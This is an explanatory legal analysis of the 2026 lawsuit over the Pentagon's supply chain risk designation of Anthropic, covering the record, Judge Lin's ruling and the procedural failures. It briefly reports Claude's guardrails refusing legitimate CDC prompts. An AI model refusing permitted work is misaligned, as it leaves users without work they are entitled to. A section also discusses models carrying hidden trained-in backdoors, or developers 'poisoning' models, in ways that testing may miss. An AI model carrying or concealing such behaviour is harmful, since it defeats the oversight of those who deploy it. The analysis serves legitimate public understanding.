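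The incident shows that a vendor's design choices can interfere with legitimate government work, which matters when an agency decides whether to rely on a product. But it is weak evidence of bad intent. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem after learning of it. Lin found nothing in the record suggesting that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or was unhappy with the solution.

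The other matter was an internal memorandum that Amodei sent to Anthropic's employees on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon announced that it was cutting ties. The news site The Information published it, and Michael cited the article in his declaration of 17 March. In the memorandum, Amodei criticized the Pentagon and OpenAI, a rival company that was announcing its own deal with the department. He called OpenAI's employees "gullible", the safeguards in its deal "safety theater", and much of the two organizations' messaging "just straight up lies". He also wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic for not supporting President Trump and for supporting AI regulation. Amodei soon apologized, as Nolan (2026) reported on 6 March in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*.

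This is the angriest statement from Anthropic in the record, and it would have supported Michael's description of a hostile company if it had come before the decision. The government's own index dates the article 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, and Lin found no sign that any official had known of the memorandum before then. The article may have appeared before Anthropic was notified, since Hegseth's letter did not go out until 8:48 p.m. on 4 March, according to the complaint quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, but Hegseth had already made the decision. Amodei was also reacting to the government's announcement, so his anger cannot explain why the government made it.

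### When the Pentagon wrote down its reasons

Hegseth announced the decision on Friday 27 February and called it final. Michael's memorandum followed on Monday 2 March, and the joint recommendation and formal determination came on Tuesday 3 March. All but one of the Pentagon documents offered in support of the designation date from those two days in March or from the lawsuit.

The exception is the vendor's 13-page due diligence report, dated 26 February, the day before Hegseth's announcement but two days after he threatened Anthropic with the designation. An earlier warning from an independent source could have helped the government a great deal, but Lin found that the report contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon said it had relied on.

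The government did not dispute this order of events, but its lawyers argued that a secretary may prefer a particular outcome before the formal process begins. They cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court upheld an agency's second decision to end an immigration program even though the agency had plainly wanted that result all along. On this view, Hegseth told his staff what he wanted, and they then did the legal work properly.

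Lin distinguished *Texas*, where the agency had spent six weeks on an issue it had already considered once. The Supreme Court thought that was enough for a genuine reconsideration, but Michael had one business day. Lin inferred from this and the lack of earlier documents that the Pentagon had created the record afterward to justify a decision Hegseth had already made.

Speed alone would not prove this, because Michael had been negotiating with Anthropic for three months and could have known his reasons well before he wrote them down. If he had, there would probably be some record of them from January or February, such as an internal message or a request for a security review, but the government produced none.

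### The earlier clearances

The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the dispute. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Top Secret clearance that followed covered its personnel as well as its facilities.

In June 2025, Claude received a "High" authorization under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, the government's system for approving cloud services, and approval for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the highest levels for unclassified information.

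The two disputed restrictions were in force throughout. The officials who approved the company and its product evidently did not think these terms made it a security risk.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, had worked closely with the Pentagon since 2024. He swore that no one had ever told him of a supply chain risk involving the company, its employees or its products. The government offered no evidence against this. It also did not dispute that, outside the talks over the restrictions, Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

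The government argued that the Pentagon lost trust in Anthropic during the negotiations, which no earlier clearance could have ruled out. The clearances still make it important to know what had changed. The two restrictions were old, and Anthropic had offered to give up most of the others.

The government argued that trust was already in question during the talks, citing an email in which Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for "trust". Lin read the email as a request that Anthropic trust the Pentagon with "all lawful use cases". She found no discussion of Anthropic's trustworthiness in the record from before the dispute became public.

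### How the government defended the record

The government mainly argued that courts should defer to the Pentagon's expertise in predicting security risks. Such predictions can rest on experience and judgment that leave little written evidence. At the July hearing, government lawyer James Harlow said the Pentagon's worries were well founded and asked Lin to respect its officials' judgment, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* (2026). Lin accepted that she owed deference, but she still required the officials to state some reason for thinking that Anthropic would commit sabotage, and she found none.

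The government also added Michael's two declarations to the administrative record. Agencies cannot justify a decision in court with reasons they thought of later, but they may explain more fully the reasons they had at the time. The government said the declarations gave this kind of explanation. Some passages do, such as Michael's account of the 4 December meeting, which explains a phrase in the memorandum. His use of the leaked memorandum does not, because he could not have relied on it when he wrote his analysis. Lin considered the declarations but took the need for them as another sign that the original record was too thin for a court to review properly.

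She also admitted a declaration by Ramasamy about how Claude works on military systems, which the record did not cover. The government objected that Anthropic should have sent this information to the Pentagon instead of filing it in court. Lin replied that the company had not known the basis for the designation until after it sued. The government's objection had slight merit, because Anthropic received Michael's memorandum in March, before its thirty days to appeal within the Pentagon had run out, and could still have responded. But the designation had been in force since the day Anthropic learned of it.

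Lin's inferences are more open to challenge on appeal than the undisputed facts, because summary judgment requires a judge to draw reasonable inferences in favor of the losing side. The D.C. Circuit also viewed the Pentagon's evidence more favorably than Lin did. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label when it upheld the parallel designation in September.

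## Could Anthropic have disabled or sabotaged Claude on military systems?

According to the evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic could not have switched off or altered a copy of Claude already running on a military system. It could have shaped a model's behavior before delivering it, as every AI developer can. The government at first warned mainly that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but by the end of the case it was warning about what the company might build into the next version. The government never offered evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model or planned to.

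### What the Pentagon feared

In his memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael was most concerned about Claude failing during combat. He wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change the model's behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed its red lines. The Pentagon was using Claude to analyze data, write memos and help generate battle plans, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), a WIRED article, so losing it without warning could have done harm. The fear was natural because a company that runs software on its own servers can usually cut off a customer at will.

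Michael also raised the problem of "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. This could happen without any ill intent.

He also warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor is usually a concealed way into a system from outside, and an intruder needs a connection to the system to use it. In AI, the word can also mean a behavior that a developer has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular input triggers it. The developer would not need access to the model after training.

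Michael's other concern was new versions. He wrote that because the technology is opaque, a new model could include an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that introduced vulnerabilities and was hard to detect. The government's lawyers later called this threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic would deliberately corrupt a model before handing it over.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the administrative record that described, even in general terms, how Anthropic could access a running model or disable it. Michael did not discuss the Pentagon's own testing of Claude or explain why that testing would miss drift or a hidden bias.

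### How Claude gets onto a military system

Most of what is publicly known about this process comes from two Anthropic executives, who described it in sworn declarations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained how models like Claude work and how they go wrong. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, explained how the Pentagon receives and runs them. Lin called their account "detailed and undisputed". In outline, the process works like this:

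1. Anthropic trains a model and provides it to the Pentagon or to one of the Pentagon's main contractors. The company has no other role in deploying it.
2. Outside cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model's security and evaluate its behavior. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its responses with model baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise this evaluation, but it does respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.
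3. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the model for operational use.
4. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see the prompts that military users enter, and it cannot change the model or shut it down.
5. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The new model goes through the same testing and approval.

Ramasamy wrote on 20 March that Anthropic has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to modify or disable a model during an operation. He added that the company could provide updates only with approval from the government and its cloud provider, which *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* identified as Amazon Web Services.

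Ramasamy's account also contradicts the claim about drift. A deployed model is static, so it does not keep learning as people use it, and he swore that it cannot degrade or change on its own. Drift as Michael described it required Anthropic to introduce new data, and the company had no way to do that to a running model. A static model can still become outdated as the world changes, but the Pentagon can replace it.

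Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a built-in monitoring tool that records a risk score for prompts. The tool cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior, whereas the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene in real time. Anthropic has no access to Claude Gov's risk scores, and Lin did not say who does.

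This arrangement makes Michael's main scenario less plausible for another reason. In that scenario, Anthropic would cut off Claude when the military crossed a red line, but the company had no direct way of knowing when that happened. It might have heard about a use from a contractor, as one of its executives had questioned a particular military use of Claude in a conversation with a Pentagon software vendor. But it would still have had no way to shut Claude off.

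The declarations do not rule out Anthropic having some influence over how Claude behaves in military hands. Anthropic trains the model, and the effects of that training remain after delivery. The company acknowledged this to the D.C. Circuit, saying that it could influence the Pentagon's models "only prior to operational deployment". Kaplan explained that language models can act against the goals of the people who trained them, or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little human supervision. Those are reasons for a military to be careful with AI, but they concern accidents rather than sabotage.

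### How the government's case changed

In a declaration of 17 March, Michael told Lin it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a court filing that AFP obtained, the government similarly warned that Anthropic could disable its technology or "preemptively alter" the model's behavior, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military* (2026). The Pentagon also told the court that it was working with cloud providers to ensure Anthropic's leaders could not make "unilateral changes" to the Claude systems already in place.

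Ramasamy replied three days later. On 24 March, the day of the preliminary injunction hearing, Michael signed a second declaration in which he no longer claimed that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. The only risk he discussed was in model updates. He also said the Pentagon was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions". The government never told Lin that this audit had found anything.

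The change was less clear in the Washington case. The D.C. Circuit had asked both sides how Claude operates once the Pentagon has deployed it. By late April, Michael had submitted another declaration there, listing ways that Anthropic could affect its models before delivery and ways that it could "continue to affect" them afterward. He referred to Anthropic engineers with security clearances who might have access to a deployed model. Anthropic answered that only the Pentagon could give them that access, and that they would work under its oversight and on its instructions. An engineer with access could conceivably abuse it, but that risk is much narrower than a remote shutdown, and the Pentagon can remove it by refusing access.

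By the summary judgment stage in Lin's court, the government had dropped the original theory. Its lawyers wrote that whether Anthropic has real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They named the threat as "model poisoning", arguing that Anthropic could secretly change a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said at the July hearing that the government had shifted its argument to what Anthropic could do before deployment only after learning that the company had no control afterward. Lin agreed that the justifications had shifted, and counted this against the government when considering whether its stated reasons were genuine. She reasoned that if the Pentagon's Emil Michael had really believed in March that Anthropic was likely to shut off Claude during a battle, the government would presumably have made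 that risk central to its defense of the designation.

The newer argument predates the lawsuit, however. Michael had written in his original memorandum that Anthropic might secretly alter the model "in advance" as well as during operations, and the March court filing made the same point. Lin said the concern about new versions appeared secondary in the memorandum, which seems fair given how much Michael wrote about sudden failures in combat. The government later dropped the argument about sudden failures and kept the one about new versions.

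That made the case for the designation much less urgent. The military must act immediately if a supplier could disable a weapon system tomorrow, but it has time to investigate and hear from the supplier if the danger lies in a model it has not yet installed.

The newer argument also fits poorly with the contract dispute. In March the government told Lin that it would not have taken the challenged actions if Anthropic had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause. But agreeing to a clause would not stop a company from poisoning its model. The government's lawyers seemed to recognize this by the summer, when they wrote that the risk existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights.

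### The case for distrusting an opaque model

The government's best remaining argument rested on the fact that a large language model is a "black box". People can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot readily see why it produced a given answer. Even with a complete copy of Claude, the Pentagon cannot tell by inspecting it how it will act in a situation that nobody has tested.

James Harlow, the government's lawyer, told Lin that this made the supplier's character unusually important. According to Parloff's account of the July hearing, Harlow said nothing prevented Anthropic from adopting a new policy position and building it into a model as a guardrail, without necessarily telling the Pentagon. His argument did not require Anthropic to be malicious. The company might sincerely believe it was preventing a wrong, but its motive would matter little to a commander whose system refused a lawful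 request at a critical moment.

Harlow cited Claude's refusal of prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example of how the problem might appear. Lin pointed out that this was the commercial model, but the incident suggests that a government user may discover a guardrail only when the model refuses.

The pace of AI development strengthens the argument. Harlow said the Pentagon needs access to the latest models, and each one is a new product it must evaluate. Sharon Swingle, who argued for the government in Washington, told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). One of the judges, Gregory Katsas, was willing to set aside the worry about a real-time kill switch but still saw the model's unpredictability as a concern.

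All of this applies to Anthropic's competitors too. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other black box AI model. Every developer trains its models before delivery, and any of them could adopt a new policy or conceal a change. The government therefore had to show why Anthropic in particular was likely to misuse an ability that all of them have, and it relied on its loss of trust in the company.

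### Lin's answer

Lin doubted that AI was as exceptional as Harlow suggested. At the hearing she asked about drones, since a manufacturer could hide self-destruct software in any new shipment. Harlow replied that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to examine as it would hardware or even traditional software. In her ruling, Lin wrote that many defense technology vendors could try to add unwanted functions through an update without being detected. The Pentagon already depends on the honesty of suppliers whose products it cannot fully check, although the problem may well be harder with AI.

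She then considered the models that the Pentagon already had separately from those it might receive later. Anthropic had given evidence that the Pentagon tests each existing model extensively before deployment, including in the scenarios where it intends to use the model. The government introduced no evidence that this testing would miss vulnerabilities that Anthropic had added. Its lawyers also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in one of their arguments for summary judgment, which made it harder for them to suggest that the tests were inadequate.

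Lin reasoned that the Pentagon controls when it deploys future models, so Anthropic could not force a new version onto a military system. The Pentagon could keep the old version, test the new one for longer, or stop using Claude. She therefore saw no emergency that would excuse the Pentagon from telling Anthropic about its concerns and letting the company respond before the designation.

This answers the concern about urgency well but does not fully resolve the one about opacity. Control over deployment helps a buyer most when the buyer can tell a safe model from a compromised one. Testing can reveal unwanted behavior but cannot prove that a model has none, because testers can try only a small share of the situations it may encounter. A normal evaluation might miss a behavior that a developer designed to appear only under rare conditions.

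Lin called such interference an "undisputedly hypothetical risk" but did not rule that it was impossible. She decided the case on the evidence the two sides had given her. Ramasamy works for Anthropic and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the government offered nothing to contradict his sworn account. Michael's memorandum did not help the government, because Lin considered its claims about access and backdoors conclusory and found no evidence for them.

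The government's silence is stronger evidence about remote access than about some other points, because the Pentagon and its cloud provider run the systems that host Claude and were very well placed to know whether Anthropic could reach a deployed model. If it could, one of their engineers could have said so under oath. None did, and the government retreated from the claim that Anthropic had such access. Together, these facts are good evidence that Anthropic had no remote means of shutting Claude down.

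It is weaker evidence about a well-hidden behavior, since the Pentagon might not know about it. An audit that found nothing would be reassuring but not conclusive. On hidden behavior, the record supports only the finding that nobody had shown a reason to suspect Anthropic of concealing anything in Claude. The Pentagon would face the same uncertainty with any replacement model.

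## Did Anthropic fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk?

In its August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage" a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She also found no good reason to infer that a company that refused the term would go on to commit sabotage. The government conceded that no statute allowed the contractor boycott.

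### The government's argument

The Pentagon's position changed between the designation and the lawsuit. In his March memorandum, Under Secretary Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" through its contract terms, and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk". On that view, the restrictions were themselves the subversion. The government's lawyers instead treated them as evidence of what Anthropic might do later. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

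1. Anthropic refused to permit all lawful uses, questioned a military use of Claude and criticized the Pentagon in public, so the Pentagon could no longer trust it.
2. Claude is opaque, so a supplier that the Pentagon cannot trust might subvert a new version without anyone noticing.
3. Predicting how likely that is falls within the Pentagon's expertise, not a judge's.
4. The court should therefore defer to the Pentagon's prediction.

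This argument is better than Michael's. A contract term does not change the software, and in March Lin found it hard to see how anyone could sabotage a system by announcing usage restrictions. But a buyer can reasonably infer a supplier's future behavior from its current behavior, and Section 3252 does not require the Pentagon to wait until damage occurs.

At the July hearing, Lin asked whether the government could label a contractor a potential subversive because it did not trust the company. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, said distrust was not enough and the Pentagon needed "articulable facts", according to Parloff. Besides the refusal, he cited Anthropic's public disclosure of the negotiations and Michael's questions about how it safeguarded classified details. He also cited Amodei's leaked memorandum, although Lin found no sign that officials knew of it when they made the decision.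 Harlow argued that these facts meant more together than separately.

Harlow put particular weight on the Anthropic executive's question. He said the executive had asked whether it was right to use Claude in a military operation that was still under way, and that the question had concerned the Pentagon's main contractor. He would not give details in public. Harlow saw the question as evidence of a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a future model.

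The Pentagon's purchasing rules lend some support to using public statements as evidence. DFARS's *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), a standard notice to bidders, reserves the Pentagon's right to consider "information, public and non-public" when it uses Section 3252. Officials did not have to ignore what Amodei told the press, though the First Amendment limits what they may do in response.

### Who counts as an adversary

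Neither the US Code nor the Pentagon's notice to bidders defines "adversary" for Section 3252. Judges usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning in context.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued that an adversary must be aligned with a foreign threat or act in its service. The dictionaries it cited do not prove this. Merriam-Webster's definition is "one that contends with, opposes, or resists", which could describe any stubborn negotiator, and Black's Law Dictionary gives opposing counsel as its main example. The group therefore had to rely on the surrounding words. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" do suggest an enemy rather than a difficult business partner, but a domestic company could be that kind of enemy if it planted malicious code for money or out of ideology. Congress could have written "foreign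 adversary" if it had wanted to exclude such companies.

Lin did not decide whether a domestic company can be an adversary. In March she assumed that it can, and in August she did not rule that the word covers only foreigners. Her August ruling described the usual targets of Section 3252 as foreign actors or hostile parties that do little federal business, which could include a hostile American company. The better reading is probably that a domestic company can qualify, but only if it is hostile to the United States and not merely in a dispute with the Pentagon.

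The judge rejected the broadest reading of the definition. She wrote that an IT supplier does not become a potential adversary of the country by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms, even if this makes the Pentagon doubt its trustworthiness. At the March hearing, she had understood the government to be claiming that any vendor who pushed back became an adversary, and she called that position "deeply troubling".

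### What sabotage and subversion mean

Lin wrote that Section 3252 targets "covert acts or hacks," not the positions a company openly takes on its contract. This defeats Michael's original argument, because Anthropic had told the Pentagon which two uses it would not permit, and that did not change how any military system worked.

However, Section 3252 does not contain the word "covert." Lin inferred it from the verbs in the definition and from a Senate committee's concern in 2010 about malicious code. Sabotage is usually secret but does not have to be. The Black's definition that the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation quoted requires "deliberate damage" to equipment, and someone who smashes a radar set in front of witnesses has still sabotaged it. The three verbs clearly all involve interference with the system itself. Lin could have reached the same result on that basis, because a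 supplier does not interfere with a system by offering a product on limited terms.

The government's later argument fits the wording of the legal definition much better. If Anthropic secretly trained a new version of Claude to refuse certain lawful military requests but meant well, "maliciously" would be an awkward description, since Black's defines it as "in a spirit of ill will". But "otherwise subvert" would probably cover a hidden change meant to deny the military the use of its own system. Black's definition of sabotage even includes the "knowingly defective production" of materials for national defense.

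Lin objected to this version of the argument because the government had not shown why Anthropic might produce a poisoned model. She did not suggest that such a model would fall outside Section 3252.

### From distrust to sabotage

Lin wrote that the government had not explained its "inferential leap" from Anthropic's "forthright insistence on the usage restrictions" to the fear that the company would poison its models. The executive who asked about the military operation had taken no further action. Lin added that it would be surprising for Anthropic to turn to sabotage after months of cordial negotiations. Claude's opacity did not support the government's case, because the government had conceded that other developers' models carry the same risk.

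Anthropic's willingness to fight for the restriction in the contract is evidence of openness, since a supplier planning to hide a restriction in its software would have little reason to do that first. Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point at the hearing. A company willing to lose a large contract over a restriction might also be willing to impose it secretly. But believing that Anthropic would turn to deception after losing the open argument would require some sign of dishonesty, such as an earlier undisclosed restriction or a false statement about how a model behaved, and the government offered none.

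Harlow's account of the executive's question might have helped if the administrative record had supported it, but the record contained none of these details, even though courts can examine sensitive evidence in private. A lawyer's description at a hearing is not evidence. Even on Harlow's account, the executive had a moral doubt about one operation, which is very different from a plan to tamper with the model.

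Lin also wrote that counting distrust alone as a supply chain risk would be a "breathtakingly broad" interpretation of the law. The Pentagon may use Section 3252 only when "necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk". Under that interpretation, a secretary could meet much of this requirement just by declaring that he did not trust a company. Lin wrote that it would also undermine the rules that protect contractors from arbitrary exclusion, since the Pentagon could label a supplier it found "arrogant" a supply chain risk instead of going through suspension or debarment.

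The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation made a constitutional version of this argument. When Congress delegates power to the executive branch, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The group argued that the Pentagon's power would have no real limit if every opponent in a contract negotiation could be an adversary. It said courts should prefer a reading that avoids this constitutional problem. Lin read the statute similarly but did not rule on whether the broader reading would be unconstitutional.

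The government could fairly reply that section 3252 would still apply only to national security systems, and that the secretary would still have to make written findings and notify Congress. Harlow's demand for "articulable facts" is also a limit. But written findings and notices do little to narrow the range of companies the Pentagon can target, and the facts Harlow relied on were not unusual. Many contractors bargain hard, ask how the military uses their products or criticize government policy.

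### Why deference did not save the designation

The government argued that Lin's review had to be "most deferential" because the Pentagon was making a prediction within its special expertise. But deference applies more to the prediction than to the meaning of the law. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, federal judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, even if the agency's reading is plausible. The Pentagon's claim to expertise in supply chains therefore did not allow it to treat hard bargaining as subversion.

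On the prediction itself, Lin wrote that "even according maximum deference" she could not find that Anthropic met the definition, because the government had given no articulable reason to suspect it of planning a covert act. She saw nothing connecting the Pentagon's conclusion to the facts. Deference would have mattered if the evidence had supported both sides. For instance, if the Pentagon had found unexplained code in a Claude model, and its experts had judged the code dangerous while Anthropic's called it harmless, Lin would have had a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's judgment.

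She added that her conclusion was "especially true" because the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help. This is a weaker point about the definition, since a real saboteur would still be a supply chain risk even if the Pentagon had an easier way to remove it. The option of ordinary procurement is more relevant to whether the designation was *necessary*, a separate requirement under Section 3252.

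### Three test cases

The definition is easiest to apply to a supplier that plants malicious code. A company that hid a program in a military command system to send troop locations to a foreign government would plainly be a supply chain risk. The relevant facts are whether the company acted deliberately and whether the code could affect a national security system. Credible intelligence about a plan to insert the code should be enough. Readers might disagree about an American company that planted malicious code purely out of anger over a lost contract. If an adversary needs a foreign link, that company would fall outside the definition, which would be an odd gap in a law meant to protect weapons and intelligence systems.

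A harder case is a supplier that threatens in wartime to disable a system already in use unless the military changes its tactics. The definition seems to cover this, although a strict reading of Lin's phrase "covert acts" might exclude it because the threat is open. The definition includes interference meant to "deny" or "disrupt" the use of a system, and deliberately disabling one during a battle is sabotage in the ordinary sense, even if the supplier gives a warning.

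Much would depend on what the supplier threatened and whether it could carry out the threat. Shutting down software the military already has is very different from declining to provide the next version. The contract also matters, because a company that ends its service on the agreed terms and with proper notice may cause serious trouble without subverting anything. Michael's memorandum described a danger of this kind, but the record contains no such threat from Anthropic, and undisputed evidence showed that the company could not shut down a deployed model.

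Anthropic refused a contract term and offered an orderly exit. It disclosed its restrictions, left the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere and did not interfere with the systems the Pentagon already had. Kelly Dunbar, who argued for Anthropic in the parallel case in Washington, said the government can simply not buy a model that does not meet its needs, Bloomberg reported.

Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. A commander may indeed not know whether a planned use falls within the contract. That is a good reason to choose a different supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do. But calling it a supply chain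 risk under Section 3252 would mean treating possible disagreement as possible sabotage. The Pentagon's case would have been much stronger if Anthropic had lied about its restrictions or kept some secret. The appeals court in Washington later upheld the parallel designation, but under the broader Section 4713.

### Why the contractor boycott was illegal

The government conceded in its brief that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the boycott, so the boycott's legality did not depend on what "adversary" or "sabotage" means. Because a federal agency has only the powers that the law gives it, the government could not defend the boycott as legal and could only argue that Lin had no power to review it.

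That argument concerned "final agency action", the kind of decision that a court can ordinarily review under the APA. Under *Bennett v. Spear*, a 1997 Supreme Court case, an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The rule keeps courts from interfering while officials are still deciding.

The government said that Hegseth's post did not qualify. Its lawyers argued that he had no authority to order such a broad boycott, so Lin should assume that he had not meant to. In March they had told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

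Lin relied on Hegseth's own words. As head of the department, he had written that the ban took effect "immediately" and that the decision was "final". An informal announcement can be a final action, and Lin compared the post to a press release in which the Environmental Protection Agency said it would no longer consider certain human studies of pesticide safety. The D.C. Circuit treated that press release as a binding rule in 2003.

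Until the preliminary injunction in late March, any company that did business with both Anthropic and the Pentagon was violating the order in Hegseth's post. Several law firms warned clients about the order's possible reach and suggested that contractors might want to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. The Pentagon could also have enforced the ban quietly by not giving new work to companies that ignored it, because it has wide freedom to choose its contractors.

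The government had a point that an order nobody has the power to issue creates no valid legal duty. A contractor that ignored the post might well have won in court, but few companies would risk their military business to find out. Lin also saw that the government's argument would defeat the purpose of judicial review. If an official's lack of authority kept an action from being final, courts could not review the clearest cases of officials exceeding their powers.

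The government also never clearly abandoned the order. In March, its lawyer refused to accept an injunction against the boycott and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed". In July, Harlow told the judge that the boycott was no longer part of the case, but suggested that she could send the matter back to Hegseth to clarify whether the boycott existed.

Lin found it harder to classify the other part of the post, in which Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that this was already a final decision, since he had told his staff to make the designation rather than consider whether one was justified. The government replied that legal consequences followed only from the formal determination on 3 March. Lin called the question a "close call" and did not decide it, because the designation was unlawful even if she treated the post and the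 formal determination as a single action.

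## Which required steps did the Pentagon skip?

Judge Lin found that the Pentagon skipped three required steps before designating Anthropic. It did not analyze milder measures, did not discuss them in its notices to Congress, and took its risk assessment from the wrong official. Lin also held that the government violated the Constitution by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. These failures would have made the designation unlawful even if Anthropic had fit the definition of a supply chain risk.

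### No analysis of milder measures

Section 3252 allows an exclusion only if the secretary finds in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth repeated that phrase in his determination and in his letter to Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called such statements "boilerplate" in its August ruling, because nothing in the record showed that anyone at the Pentagon had identified and considered an alternative. The Michael memorandum did not discuss any alternatives. Michael later swore that the Pentagon had considered whether less restrictive means could reduce the risk, but he did not say which means it had considered or why they would have failed.

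Lin inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without doing the analysis. She cited a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision that an agency breaks the law when it gives "mere lip service" to a standard and then ignores it. The statute doesn't specify how much reasoning the "determination in writing" must contain, as the government could point out, but it does require the secretary to tell Congress which measures the Pentagon considered and why they were inadequate, which he can't do unless the Pentagon has considered some.

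The Pentagon had several milder options. The simplest was to stop buying Claude, which Lin said it could do under its ordinary procurement powers. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered more than once to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems.

The Pentagon could also have kept the version of Claude it had already tested and refused new ones while it investigated, which would have addressed the fear of a poisoned update. Or it could have used Section 3252 more narrowly, since the statute applies to particular purchases. Hegseth instead excluded Anthropic from all purchases for national security systems, with no end date.

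The government's best argument that ordinary procurement measures weren't enough was that the debarment rules might not fully address its concern about Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Pentagon could presumably have closed that gap by writing its own requirement into the relevant contracts. No Pentagon official had analyzed the problem in writing before the designation, so Lin had no such analysis to defer to.

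### The notices to Congress

Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees when he made the designation. Section 3252 requires such letters to discuss the less intrusive measures that the Pentagon had considered, but his did not.

This is the clearest of the statutory violations because anyone can read the letters and see that the discussion is missing, whereas Lin had to infer what Hegseth had or had not considered. The omission is also serious because Section 3252 gives the supplier no hearing and lets the Pentagon keep its reasons secret, so the committees may be the only people outside the executive branch who can check a designation before it does damage.

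The government replied that Congress had not asked for more information. Lin answered that this did not show what Congress would have done if Hegseth had briefed it properly. A committee that received a list of rejected alternatives might have asked why Amodei's offer of an orderly handover was not on it.

### The wrong official

The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary of defense for intelligence. The assessment of Anthropic came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

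Michael explained that the Pentagon had reorganized several times in 2025 and that his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI because of its expertise. That is a sensible reason to give the work to a technical office, and by then the statute no longer required the intelligence assessment. But the regulation still did, and Michael did not say that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable or that the Pentagon had amended the regulation. Lin therefore held that the designation violated the department's own rules.

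The rule also had a practical purpose here, because an intelligence official who took no part in the negotiations could have asked whether Anthropic was dangerous or just difficult to deal with.

### Did the errors matter?

Lin wrote in the heading of this part of her ruling that Hegseth and the Pentagon "concede they committed procedural errors", but in the text below it she described only an argument that any irregularities were harmless. Under the harmless error doctrine, a court does not overturn a decision because of a mistake that made no difference, so an agency does not have to repeat a whole process because, for example, it sent a letter a day late.

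The government argued that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action", meaning that Hegseth would have designated Anthropic whatever the result of the missing analysis. This argument is risky because the government comes close to admitting that the outcome was fixed in advance.

Lin applied a strict Ninth Circuit test, under which an error is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the substance of the decision. She also cited a D.C. Circuit rule that an agency's complete failure to follow a required procedure is not harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. She wrote that the skipped steps were central to the designation and that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

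The government had to rule out any effect from a better memorandum, so Lin did not have to find that one would have changed Hegseth's mind. That seems very unlikely, since he had already publicly announced a final decision. But Michael's assessment contained a basic technical mistake about Anthropic's access to Claude that another official might have caught.

She supported this conclusion with a line from a recent D.C. Circuit case, *Hesai*, about a company that had no opportunity to respond before the Pentagon blacklisted it. The quotation fits the constitutional error better than the statutory ones, because Section 3252 gives suppliers no right to respond.

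### The right to a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Companies have this protection too. Due process normally requires the government to tell those affected what it plans to do and why, and to give them a fair chance to object before it acts. An exchange of letters can satisfy this requirement.

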